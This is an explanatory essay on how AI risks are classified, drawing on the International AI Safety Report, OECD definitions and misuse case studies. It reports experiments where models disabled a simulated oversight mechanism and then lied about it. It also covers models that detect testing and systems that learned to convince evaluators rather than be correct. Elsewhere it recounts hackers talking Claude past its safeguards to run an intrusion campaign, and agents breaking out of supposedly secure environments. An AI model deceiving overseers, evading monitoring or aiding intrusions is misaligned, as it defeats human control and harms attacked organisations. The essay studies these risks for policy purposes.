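# Classifying AI risks: misuse, systemic risk and manipulation

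## What is being classified, and why do the categories matter?

AI risk classification sorts the harms that artificial intelligence causes, or might cause, into categories. Legislators base legal duties on these categories. AI companies use them to decide which dangers to test for, and organisations that use AI but don't develop it copy them into risk registers, which list what could go wrong and who must deal with it. Four categories recur: misuse, malfunction, systemic risk and manipulation. Their meanings vary between documents, so the same fraud or breakdown can fall into different categories.

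### The basic vocabulary

Much of the recent effort to classify AI risks concerns *general-purpose AI*, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. A chess program is narrow AI because it does only one thing. The breadth of general-purpose AI makes classification awkward, because the same ability is often both useful and dangerous. Software that writes working code can help to write malware, and software that summarises scientific papers can summarise them for someone planning an attack.

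A *model* is the trained program that turns an input into an output. A *system* is the product a company builds around one or more models. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with GPT-5, a model that processes text, images and audio, and ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other software. The distinction matters because a filter that blocks dangerous requests may belong to the system rather than the model. The company can then fix the filter without retraining the model, but another company can build on the same model and leave the filter out.

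The EU's AI Act also distinguishes between the companies involved, using definitions that appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A *provider* develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, free or for payment. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority. If a software firm builds a customer service chatbot on another company's model and sells it to a bank, the model's maker is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the chatbot, and the bank is the deployer. A customer who asks the chatbot a question is neither, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. If the chatbot misleads that customer, the three firms may dispute who is responsible.

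The most widely shared definitions of AI incidents, harms and hazards come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) drew on more than 30 existing frameworks and laws. It defines an *incident* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The *harm* may be to people's health, to critical infrastructure, to legally protected rights, or to property, communities and the environment. A *hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, and hazards include near misses.

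A wrongful arrest described in the OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* shows the difference between a hazard, an incident and a harm. A facial recognition system linked an Atlanta man to a handbag theft in Louisiana. The false match was a hazard until someone acted on it. It became an incident when the man went to jail, and the harm was the loss of ten days of his life and thousands of dollars. Investigators cleared him only after they noticed a small mole on the real suspect's face.

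*Risk* concerns harm that may happen in the future, and both the EU and the OECD define it in terms of the harm's probability and severity. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* gives the example of a chemical plant, where an explosion is a greater risk if many people live nearby because more of them would suffer from it. Neither body prescribes a formula for combining probability and severity. Simply multiplying them can hide important differences. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing €1,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing €10 million have the same expected loss of €10, though few boards would treat them alike.

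### Four ways to sort one fraud

Besides the wrongful arrest, *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a woman who came to believe she was in touch with the film star Brad Pitt. Fraudsters sent her AI-generated images and *deepfakes*, synthetic videos that pass for recordings of a real person. They asked for small sums, then larger ones, until she had given them €830,000. The table classifies her case in four ways, alongside a hiring tool that a large technology company scrapped because it discriminated against women.

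| Way of sorting | Question | Biased hiring tool | Deepfake fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Who acted, and with what intent? | Flawed design; no malice | Misuse by criminals |
| Kind of harm | What suffered? | Fundamental rights | Property and mental health |
| Scale or affected party | Who suffered, and how many? | A group: women who applied | One person |
| Model capability | What could the AI do? | Assess job applicants | Generate convincing images and video |

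None of these answers is wrong, and none can be worked out from the others. Each scheme also has a difficulty of its own.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort risks by cause to find points where someone could intervene. They ask what is mainly responsible: a person using AI as a tool (misuse), the AI system itself (misalignment, meaning that it pursues something other than what people intended), or the interaction of many actors and systems (systemic risk). They also describe a scheme from MIT that splits cause into three questions: whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it arose before or after deployment, and whether anyone intended it. All three questions have clear answers for the fraud, but not for many other risks. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented risks, many of which fitted no single category.

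Even a simple event can get several labels when it is classified by kind of harm. The OECD lists seven types: physical, psychological, reputational, economic, environmental, harm to the public interest and harm to human rights. The woman lost her money and suffered emotionally, so her case fits at least two of them.

Scale depends on what one counts. Grey and Segerie's ladder starts with harm to individuals and localities, rises to catastrophes that affect roughly a tenth of humanity, and ends with existential risks, from which there is no recovery. One defrauded woman stands on the lowest rung. Yet France alone recorded over 130,000 online scams in 2023, 8% more than the year before, and a classifier who counts the wave instead of the victim will put the same fraud higher up. (The French figure covers online scams in general, so it gives no measure of AI's share.)

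Capability is the least intuitive basis for classification, and it is easy to misapply to the Pitt case. Grey and Segerie include deception among the dangerous capabilities of AI, by which they mean a mismatch between what a model internally represents and what it outputs. The fraud doesn't fit that definition, because the people lied and the software did what they asked. The relevant capability is producing realistic images and video, which film studios also want.

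The OECD has declined to choose among the four. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out an incident form with 29 fields, selected from 88 candidates. Separate fields record how the AI was connected to the event, the type of harm, its severity, the people affected, how widely the system was in use and what task it performed. Seven fields are compulsory. They include the connection to the AI, the type of harm and the severity, but not the people affected or the task, so reports may be more detailed on some dimensions than on others. The form also does not separate some distinct causes. A single option covers both "overreliance and intentional misuse", so it groups a bank clerk who trusts a chatbot too much with a fraudster.

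### Where the cause-based scheme came from

Sorting risks by cause has probably had the most influence on international policy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short article for the policy site Lawfare, already called the division into misuse and accidents the prevailing approach. Misuse meant unethical use, most clearly with malicious intent. Accidents were harms from systems that behaved in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe found the division useful but incomplete, because it focuses attention on the last step in the causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed.

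Zwetsloot and Dafoe used Europe's railways as a historical example. On one prominent account of the First World War, interlocking railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, which helped to start and widen the war. Historians still dispute this account, but it illustrates the argument because the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe saw a possible parallel in nuclear deterrence. If AI made it easier to track another country's missiles and submarines, even a state with defensive aims might feel pressed to strike early in a crisis, and the fighting that followed need not involve any AI.

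They also argued that circumstances can in turn shape the technology. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person, and commentators at first blamed its vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Better engineering might have helped, but the pressure to take the risk would have remained.

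The crash was an accident and also had structural causes, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe saw no contradiction in that. They proposed structure as a *perspective* to use alongside the other two. People often cite the article for a three-way division into accident, misuse and structural risk, which is neater than what it proposed. Later schemes did turn the perspective into a category. Grey and Segerie call this category systemic risk, as do Bengio and colleagues, while the EU AI Act uses the same term for dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

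The older pair, "accident" and "misuse", also handles negligence poorly. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong ("x-risk" is existential risk), one commenter placed negligent but unintended disasters between the two terms. Rohin Shah, another participant, doubted that the word "accident" absolves anyone. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Shah thought "structural" was the term that suggested nobody in particular had done wrong. If Shah is right, a firm could benefit from having its failure classified as structural, and someone could easily make that argument about the Uber case.

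Governments began describing AI risks by cause in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It names "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as two sources of substantial risk from "frontier" AI, the most capable models of the day. It expresses particular concern about such risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Summaries tend to lose this distinction between causes and domains. Bengio and colleagues, whose report grew out of the summit, list misuse, control and cybersecurity side by side, though a cyberattack could result from either misuse or a loss of control.

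The signatories did not list structural risk among the sources of risk. They discussed deceptive content mainly in a separate passage, near fairness, privacy and bias, and returned to disinformation as something that frontier AI might amplify. The agreement gave countries a common vocabulary but no common scheme, since each could make its own "classifications and categorisations of risk" to suit its circumstances and laws.

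### What a category decides

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that calling an event misuse or an accident directs attention to someone who could have acted differently. For misuse, the natural question is how to change a malicious person's motives or cut off their access. For an accident, it is whether the engineers were careful and competent enough. Someone looking for structural causes suspects that replacing any one person would have left the danger about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope may matter more than whatever set the snow moving.

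Each category also requires different evidence. For misuse, investigators need to know who did it and whether AI gave them anything that existing tools would not have. For a malfunction, they need to know how often failures occur and under what conditions. A structural claim needs evidence about incentives and competition, often across a whole industry, so it is harder to prove. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted that misuse calls for experts from dual-use fields such as biotechnology, accidents call for machine learning engineers, and structural risks call for social scientists and historians, whom they thought AI policy was neglecting.

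The categories differ most visibly in the remedies they suggest. If the Pitt fraud is treated as misuse, an AI company could close the criminals' accounts, which helps only if they were using its service and cannot simply move to another. If it is treated as a weakness in the product, a developer could alter the model or its filters so that it refuses to imitate real people. If it is treated as a fault in the market, lawmakers could make banks or social platforms bear part of such losses, which would give those firms a reason to stop suspicious payments whatever software the fraudsters used. These remedies can work together, but different people have to pay for them.

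Other events involve no malicious user to block. The OECD describes a healthcare system that put White patients ahead of Black patients because it inferred medical need from cost. Developers and outside experts changed the system and cut the bias by more than 80%.

Categories may also affect which risks get attention before any harm occurs. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that the split between "AI safety", which mostly anticipates dangers from growing capabilities, and "AI ethics", which has concentrated on injustice and tangible harm, influences which risks governments and firms prioritise and which they sideline. They collected 3,555 papers from the two fields and used a language model to score how far each engaged with the other field. By this measure, 95.4% of the papers had no substantive engagement, and only 59 made a serious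 attempt to connect the two sets of concerns. The figure is weaker evidence of a divide than it looks, because the safety half of the collection rests partly on a chosen list of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, and most papers on any subject ignore the neighbouring field. The study measured what researchers write, so its data do not test the claim that the split influences what governments fund or forbid.

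## How does the International AI Safety Report sort the risks?

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 also agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. It became the *International AI Safety Report*, which appeared as an interim report in May 2024, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. All three sort risks by cause into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The risks listed under those headings have changed a good deal, and a reader who knows only the latest edition could mistake its list for a complete one.

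### Who writes it, and what governments have agreed to

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project. A team of more than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. Outside specialists read early drafts. Senior researchers, civil society groups and companies commented on a later draft. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose own models the report discusses. The writers decided which comments to accept. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

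Governments take part mainly through an Expert Advisory Panel. In 2026 its members came from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States, which had nominated a Commerce Department official for the 2025 edition, is the only country on that edition's list that is missing from the 2026 list.

PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) describes the report as "backed by over 30 countries and international organisations", which suggests more commitment than governments have made. The panel gives technical feedback only. Bengio and colleagues state that it endorses no particular policy or regulatory approach, and that the text does not necessarily represent any government's views. The writers make no policy recommendations either. That probably helps keep countries with very different AI laws in one project, though the choice of which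 risks to cover can still influence policy.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a single annual report could not keep up with the pace of AI development, so the team added shorter Key Updates. Two came out in October and November 2025. The February 2026 edition appears to be the latest full assessment.

### Three categories, eight risks

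The International AI Safety Report uses a different test for each category. A risk counts as malicious use if people deliberately use AI to cause harm, and as a malfunction if an AI system fails or behaves in an unexpected and harmful way. Systemic risks arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy, though the report notes in a footnote that the EU AI Act uses that term differently. The table shows the 2026 list beside the one from January 2025.

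| Category | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour markets; global divide in AI research; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour markets; human autonomy |

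The tests concern what a user intends, how a system behaves and how widely people use it, so one event can meet all three. Suppose dozens of banks screen payments with the same model, and fraudsters discover wording that makes it approve any payment. The fraudsters act maliciously, the model malfunctions, and the losses spread because so many banks depend on it.

Bengio and colleagues describe the categories as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and their cross-references show how much the categories overlap. They add that including a risk does not mean it is likely or severe, or that it calls for new policy.

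The International AI Safety Report places manipulation under malicious use but links it to its other two categories, systemic risks and malfunctions. Most of the discussion concerns people who use AI to deceive others. The report also describes chatbots that foster psychological dependence because their developers designed them to hold users' attention. That harm can arise without anyone intending it, and the report refers the reader to human autonomy, under systemic risks. It also raises the possibility that an AI system could manipulate people to escape oversight, and refers the reader to loss of control, under malfunctions.

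Loss of control leads to a similar cross-reference. The International AI Safety Report mainly discusses *active* loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine human control. A footnote distinguishes this from *passive* loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer direct events, even though no system has resisted them. The report discusses scenarios similar to the passive kind under human autonomy. The outcome may be much the same in both cases, but a scheme based on cause has to separate them. However, the report does not apply this scheme strictly. It discusses the case of a person who deliberately instructs an AI to undermine human control under malfunctions, even though that case meets its test for malicious use.

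### What left the scheme in 2026

The earliest version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024), already had the three categories and separately discussed the factors that contribute to many risks at once. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) kept the categories, added material on models that anyone can download, and gave more space to gaps in the evidence.

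The 2026 edition changed the scheme more. It removed the separate sections for six of the 2025 edition's 13 risks (bias, the global research divide, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright) and added one for human autonomy, leaving eight.

In the foreword, Bengio explains that the team consulted widely and then narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those at the frontier of AI capabilities. Uncertainty is greatest there, so a careful review of the evidence should be most useful. The narrower scope also avoids duplicating other work, including that of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The report traces the division between emerging risks and other AI concerns back to the Bletchley Declaration.

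Some of the risks the report calls "emerging" are not new. In January 2025 Bengio listed scams, abusive sexual imagery, biased outputs, unreliability and privacy violations as harms that were already well established. A year later the scheme kept scams, sexual imagery and unreliability but dropped bias and privacy. The three that stayed are arguably tied to the frontier, because more capable models produce more convincing fakes and act with less supervision. Yet the 2025 edition also warned that criminals could use AI to infer sensitive facts about individuals from large amounts of data, and better models would presumably help with that too. A wish to divide the work between bodies may explain the new list just as well as the definition of "emerging" does.

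The division between the safety report and the UN panel's work is imperfect. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel published its preliminary findings on 1 July 2026 under seven headings. One heading includes the environment, and another includes human rights, where bias and privacy could both fit. None mentions copyright. The panel also covers economic effects, security and personal autonomy, all of which the safety report kept. Bengio also co-chairs the panel, so the overlap can hardly be due to ignorance of the other project.

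The topics that no longer have their own sections still appear as examples. Bengio and colleagues list biased medical information as a reliability failure, along with an AI agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. (An *agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks with little human oversight.) But a company that copied the eight risks into its risk register would have no entry for discrimination or copyright, although it may be legally responsible for both.

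### The evidence dilemma

Both full editions put what Bengio and colleagues call the *evidence dilemma* at the centre of AI policy. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may adopt useless or even harmful rules, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed, perhaps until it is too late to act.

Some of the delay is scientific, because developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and tests before release often fail to show how it will behave in ordinary use. Companies also keep much of what they know about their models private for commercial reasons.

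Bengio described two kinds of arrangement that might ease the dilemma. One requires specific safety measures once new evidence of a risk appears, and the other requires a developer to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. The choice matters most when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, because only the second kind would prevent its release.

The UN panel has adopted a similar idea but emphasizes the danger of waiting. According to Xinhua, the panel warns that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. This warning leaves out the danger of acting on a mistaken belief.

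How acute the dilemma is depends on the risk, because the evidence is very uneven.

| Risk | What the evidence mostly consists of | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and crime | Documented cases, incident databases and some surveys | Reliable figures on frequency and severity |
| Influence and manipulation | Experiments on persuasion | Effects outside the laboratory |
| Cyberattacks | Company threat reports, competitions and benchmarks | How much AI adds to the number and severity of attacks |
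| Biological and chemical risks | Knowledge tests and a few trials with novices | Effects on real weapons development |
| Reliability | Known failures and benchmarks | Standard tests for agents |
| Loss of control | Laboratory demonstrations and theory | Whether the behaviour would carry over to more capable systems in real use |
| Labour markets | Employment, hiring and freelance data | Who uses AI in which occupation |
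| Human autonomy | Early studies, many of them small | Long-term effects |

Some of these gaps would remain even with more time. Fraud victims often keep quiet out of embarrassment, so the number of cases may stay uncertain. Laws and treaties restrict experiments on weapons. Decisive evidence about loss of control might come only from an actual disaster. Waiting makes more sense for labour markets, because job losses would probably appear in the statistics while governments could still respond.

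The International AI Safety Report's bibliography marks with an asterisk any paper published by an AI company or written mostly by company researchers. Asterisks are common in the discussion of cyberattacks, because developers can see how criminals use their products and outsiders usually can't. These company sources may be accurate, but the companies choose what to disclose.

### Malfunctions: everyday errors and loss of control

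Of the two malfunctions on the 2026 list, unreliable AI has already harmed people, while the severe forms of loss of control remain hypothetical.

*Reliability* is the extent to which a system works as its developer or user intends. The best-known failure is *hallucination*, in which a model presents false information as fact. Lawyers have filed briefs that cited non-existent precedents, and an AI system offered bereaved passengers a discount policy that did not exist. Other failures include making mistakes in basic arithmetic and misclassifying images when the lighting changes. Bengio and colleagues judge that hallucinations have generally become less common, but systems still often make mistakes on complex work.

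Good test results can hide such problems. Leading models pass medical examinations, but the International AI Safety Report cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Examinations use fixed questions with agreed answers, whereas a patient may leave out the most important symptom and may not notice when a confident answer is wrong.

Agents are riskier because they act before anyone has checked their work. They also become less reliable as tasks get longer. Researchers gave AI models 170 software and research tasks, from quick bug fixes to projects that take a person days. By 2025 the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human about two and a half hours. Their success rate fell below 25% on four-hour tasks and reached 80% only on tasks of 20 to 30 minutes. An employer who wants work done correctly nearly every time would therefore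 have to set tasks much shorter than two and a half hours.

Agents working together can fail in additional ways. If a lead agent divides a literature review among others, one agent's error can spread to the others' work. Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistake at the same time, so they are poor checks on one another. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of such failures in systems already in use, but they expected the risk to grow as multi-agent systems become more common.

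Developers can reduce errors by training models on difficult inputs, letting them look up facts in a database, or testing them in a closed environment first. None of these methods, alone or combined, made general-purpose AI reliable enough for the most critical uses.

The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need both the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use that ability, whether because someone instructed them to or because they were misaligned. People would also have to deploy them where they could do serious damage, for instance with access to power grids or cloud computing.

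Researchers have produced simple versions of the relevant behaviour. When they told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. The experiment shows that models had some of the necessary skills. It is weaker evidence about whether they would behave this way unprompted, because the instruction came close to telling them to break rules.

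Other experiments show how misalignment can arise without such an instruction. In one, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, because it had learned a goal that fitted its training perfectly but wasn't the intended one. In another, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

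Models have also learned to recognise when they are being tested, which could make test results unreliable, because a model that behaves well only during tests would pass. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems could not cause a loss of control, because the systems lost track of long tasks and failed at steps such as the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Some experts thought future systems could plausibly cause human extinction, while others thought AI would never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

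The scheme puts unreliable and misaligned systems in one category because the developer did not intend the result in either case. The grouping is open to question, though. A chatbot that invents a court case has failed at its task, whereas a misaligned system might be extremely competent, and more dangerous for that reason. The remedies are also less alike, because greater competence should reduce errors like the invented case but could make a misaligned system harder to stop.

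### Labour markets: small totals, uneven effects

The International AI Safety Report cites an estimate that around 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are exposed to general-purpose AI. A job is *exposed* if AI could perform or assist with some of its tasks, so a translator's job and that of a surgeon who dictates notes could both count. Workers in exposed jobs may be dismissed, produce more or see no change.

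Studies of particular tasks usually find productivity gains of 15–30% in real workplaces and 20–60% under controlled conditions. The effect on jobs depends on demand. A firm may keep its staff and sell more if customers want more of what it produces, but otherwise it can produce the same amount with fewer people.

National studies in Denmark and the United States found no relationship between AI and total employment, but narrower studies found losses. Four months after the release of ChatGPT, the number of writing jobs on one online freelance platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Separate research on freelance work found that demand fell for writing and translation but rose by 24% for machine learning programming.

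Young workers may be bearing much of AI's effect on employment. In the American occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell for early-career workers from late 2022, while it held steady or grew for older colleagues. A British study found that highly exposed firms had slowed their hiring, especially for junior posts. These results are compatible with the national ones, because junior staff in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, and gains elsewhere can offset their losses. The results don't prove that AI was the cause. Most such studies rely on exposure because there is little data on who uses AI at work, and exposed occupations may have had other problems in the same years.

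The effect on workers also depends on which parts of a job AI takes over. Bengio and colleagues describe research which found that automating the expert tasks lowers the skill a job requires, so more people can do it and wages fall. Automating the simple tasks leaves work that needs more skill and pays better, but employs fewer people. This may particularly hurt beginners, who often learn a profession through its simple tasks.

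Economists disagree about how AI will affect jobs and wages, largely because they make different assumptions about the technology. Those who expect modest effects point out that earlier waves of automation caused hardship but eventually brought new jobs and higher real wages. Pessimists reply that this depended on new tasks that people did better or more cheaply than machines. If AI comes to do nearly everything at lower cost, wages and employment could both fall sharply. Past data can't show who is right, because no earlier technology came close to doing nearly everything more cheaply than people.

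### What later events have overtaken

The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025. The previous edition was already dated when it came out in January 2025. Its writers had finished on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI announced results from a model called o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, Bengio among them, had thought out of reach. Bengio added a note to warn readers about the new results.

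Several judgements in the February 2026 edition are now out of date. Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of task AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). On a new, harder set of tasks, METR found that public models succeeded half the time on tasks of up to 27 hours. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, the report gave GPT-5 a score of about 25%. By September 2026 models had reached 94%, as Benjamin Todd noted in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

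The International AI Safety Report also gave booking travel as an example of work too complex for agents. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so they don't directly test whether agents can book travel, but the report's explanation, that agents break down on longer tasks, is now much less convincing.

Two of the February report's statements about cyberattacks also need revision. The report said that no AI was known to have carried out a real attack by itself from start to finish. In August 2026, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) described how agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. The report also said that AI lacked the precise numerical reasoning needed to break encryption. In December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while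 testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. Finding these weaknesses does not mean that the encryption has been broken, but the report's account of what AI lacked is out of date.

The assessment of reliability has held up better. METR's 27-hour figure is the task length at which a model still fails half the time, and that failure rate would be intolerable in a hospital or a power station.

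The later material on jobs is harder to weigh. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, reported an open letter in July that called for action on possible near-term economic disruption. The letter shows what its signatories fear, but it does not supply the missing data on who uses AI in which jobs or what has happened to their pay.

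## What counts as misuse?

The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues defines malicious use by the intent to cause harm, so it groups fraud with cyberattacks and weapons development, which otherwise have little in common with it. Applying this definition requires knowing what a person intended, which the company whose AI they used often has no way to find out.

### The elements of a case

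In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced that it had disrupted a hacking campaign by a group it linked to the Chinese state. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, an account by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes attempts to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers posed as a cybersecurity firm testing defences and used Claude to do much of the work.

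The case had an actor (the group), a harmful aim (breaking in), a model that helped and a safeguard that failed.

Many kinds of people and organisations misuse AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money, spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and individuals with political motives. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds insiders, who are hard to stop because they can get past checks on identity and authorisation.

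A harmful aim distinguishes misuse from ordinary use of the same abilities. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an AI capability as neutral until an actor's intentions make it risky. The model must also have helped the actor pursue that aim. Recording a burglary as AI misuse because the burglar asked a chatbot about tomorrow's weather would be of little use.

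Safeguards matter for deciding how to respond to misuse, although Bengio and colleagues' definition does not mention them. Claude had safeguards, but the hackers used persuasion to get past them. Some other models have no safeguards, so repairing them can't be the remedy in those cases.

### Uplift: how much AI adds

*Uplift* is the extra harm that an actor can do with AI. Anthropic estimates it by asking how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of an operation. The answer depends on the comparison. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, compared people who had AI with people who had only public tools such as search engines. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

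Suppose that 1,000 people a year attempt a certain fraud, and that 1% of them succeed without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI, same number of people | With AI, more people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who try | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Success rate | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Successful frauds | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Suppose AI doubles the success rate of a type of fraud and makes it easy enough that 1,500 people attempt it instead of 1,000. The number of successful frauds then triples. An experiment that gives AI to half of its volunteers can detect the doubling, but not how many more people would attempt the fraud outside the laboratory. The example also assumes that every success does the same amount of harm, which is unlikely if AI lets a fraudster approach richer victims.

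A large relative increase in the chance of a successful attack can matter less than a small one. If AI raises a lone attacker's chance from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, that chance triples. If it raises a state programme's chance from 50% to 60%, the relative increase is only a fifth, but the absolute increase is 500 times as large. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* therefore recommends reporting uplift separately for each type of actor and level of expertise.

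Some researchers dislike the term "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support, and because researchers outside AI safety use it for any gain in human performance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* calls the concept poorly defined and proposes first stating explicitly what the attacker is trying to do, then choosing a measure that fits.

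### Fraud and sexual abuse

The evidence of actual harm is strongest for crimes that use synthetic content, probably because they require little beyond a convincing fake. Bengio and colleagues describe executives who transferred millions to fraudsters after hearing a cloned voice or seeing a deepfake, and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to scammers posing as loved ones. In one study they cite, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. In another, people who had chatted with GPT-4o for five minutes thought its text was written by a human 77% of the time.

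The cost is harder to establish. AI-related investment scams cost Americans more than $632 million in 2025, according to *AI investment scams cost Americans $632 million* (Chowdhury, 2026). *Experian links AI adoption to rising fraud exposure in latest report* (Apetrei, 2026) cites a US Federal Trade Commission figure of $15.9 billion for all fraud that year, up 27% on 2024. The ratio of the two figures, about 4%, is not a reliable estimate of AI's share of fraud, because the first covers only investment scams and the two may rest on different kinds of complaint. Neither figure measures uplift, since some victims would have lost their money to a scam even without AI.

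AI-generated sexual content mostly targets women and girls. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. Schools have reported pupils who used "nudify" apps to make such pictures of classmates. Making these images used to require skill at image editing. Many of the tools are now free or cheap and require no technical skill, so the uplift is fairly clear even without a controlled trial.

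Better detection would help against fraud, because a victim who recognises a fake keeps the money. But detection still works poorly. In one experiment, people correctly identified 21.6% of AI-generated videos with warning labels, compared with 10.7% without them. Sexual images would still do much of their harm even if detection were perfect, because they humiliate the person shown whether or not viewers believe they are real. Sexual images of children are harmful even when everyone knows they are AI-generated. Prevention therefore has to start earlier, for instance by removing sexual material from the data that developers use to train image models.

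### Cyberattacks

Anthropic reported that the hackers in the November 2025 case had automated 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in only at critical decision points. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* noted scepticism among cybersecurity critics. Even if the figure is right, it measures how much of the work was automated and is weak evidence of uplift, because a state-sponsored group might have carried out the same attacks with more staff. It would be stronger evidence if the group had no skilled hackers.

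Bengio and colleagues thought AI had so far mainly made existing kinds of attack faster and larger. They could not say how much AI had increased the number of attacks, because better detection would also raise the recorded number.

AI became considerably better at hacking in 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model for cyber operations at the time, and decided against a general release. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes how a programme called Project Glasswing limited access to a few major technology companies. This was meant to let defenders repair important software before attackers had a similar model.

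Britain's AI Security Institute independently tested Claude Mythos Preview. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a step up from earlier models and a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI, separated two skills that Anthropic had mentioned together. An attacker must find a weakness in software and also write an *exploit*, which uses the weakness to do something the software should not allow.

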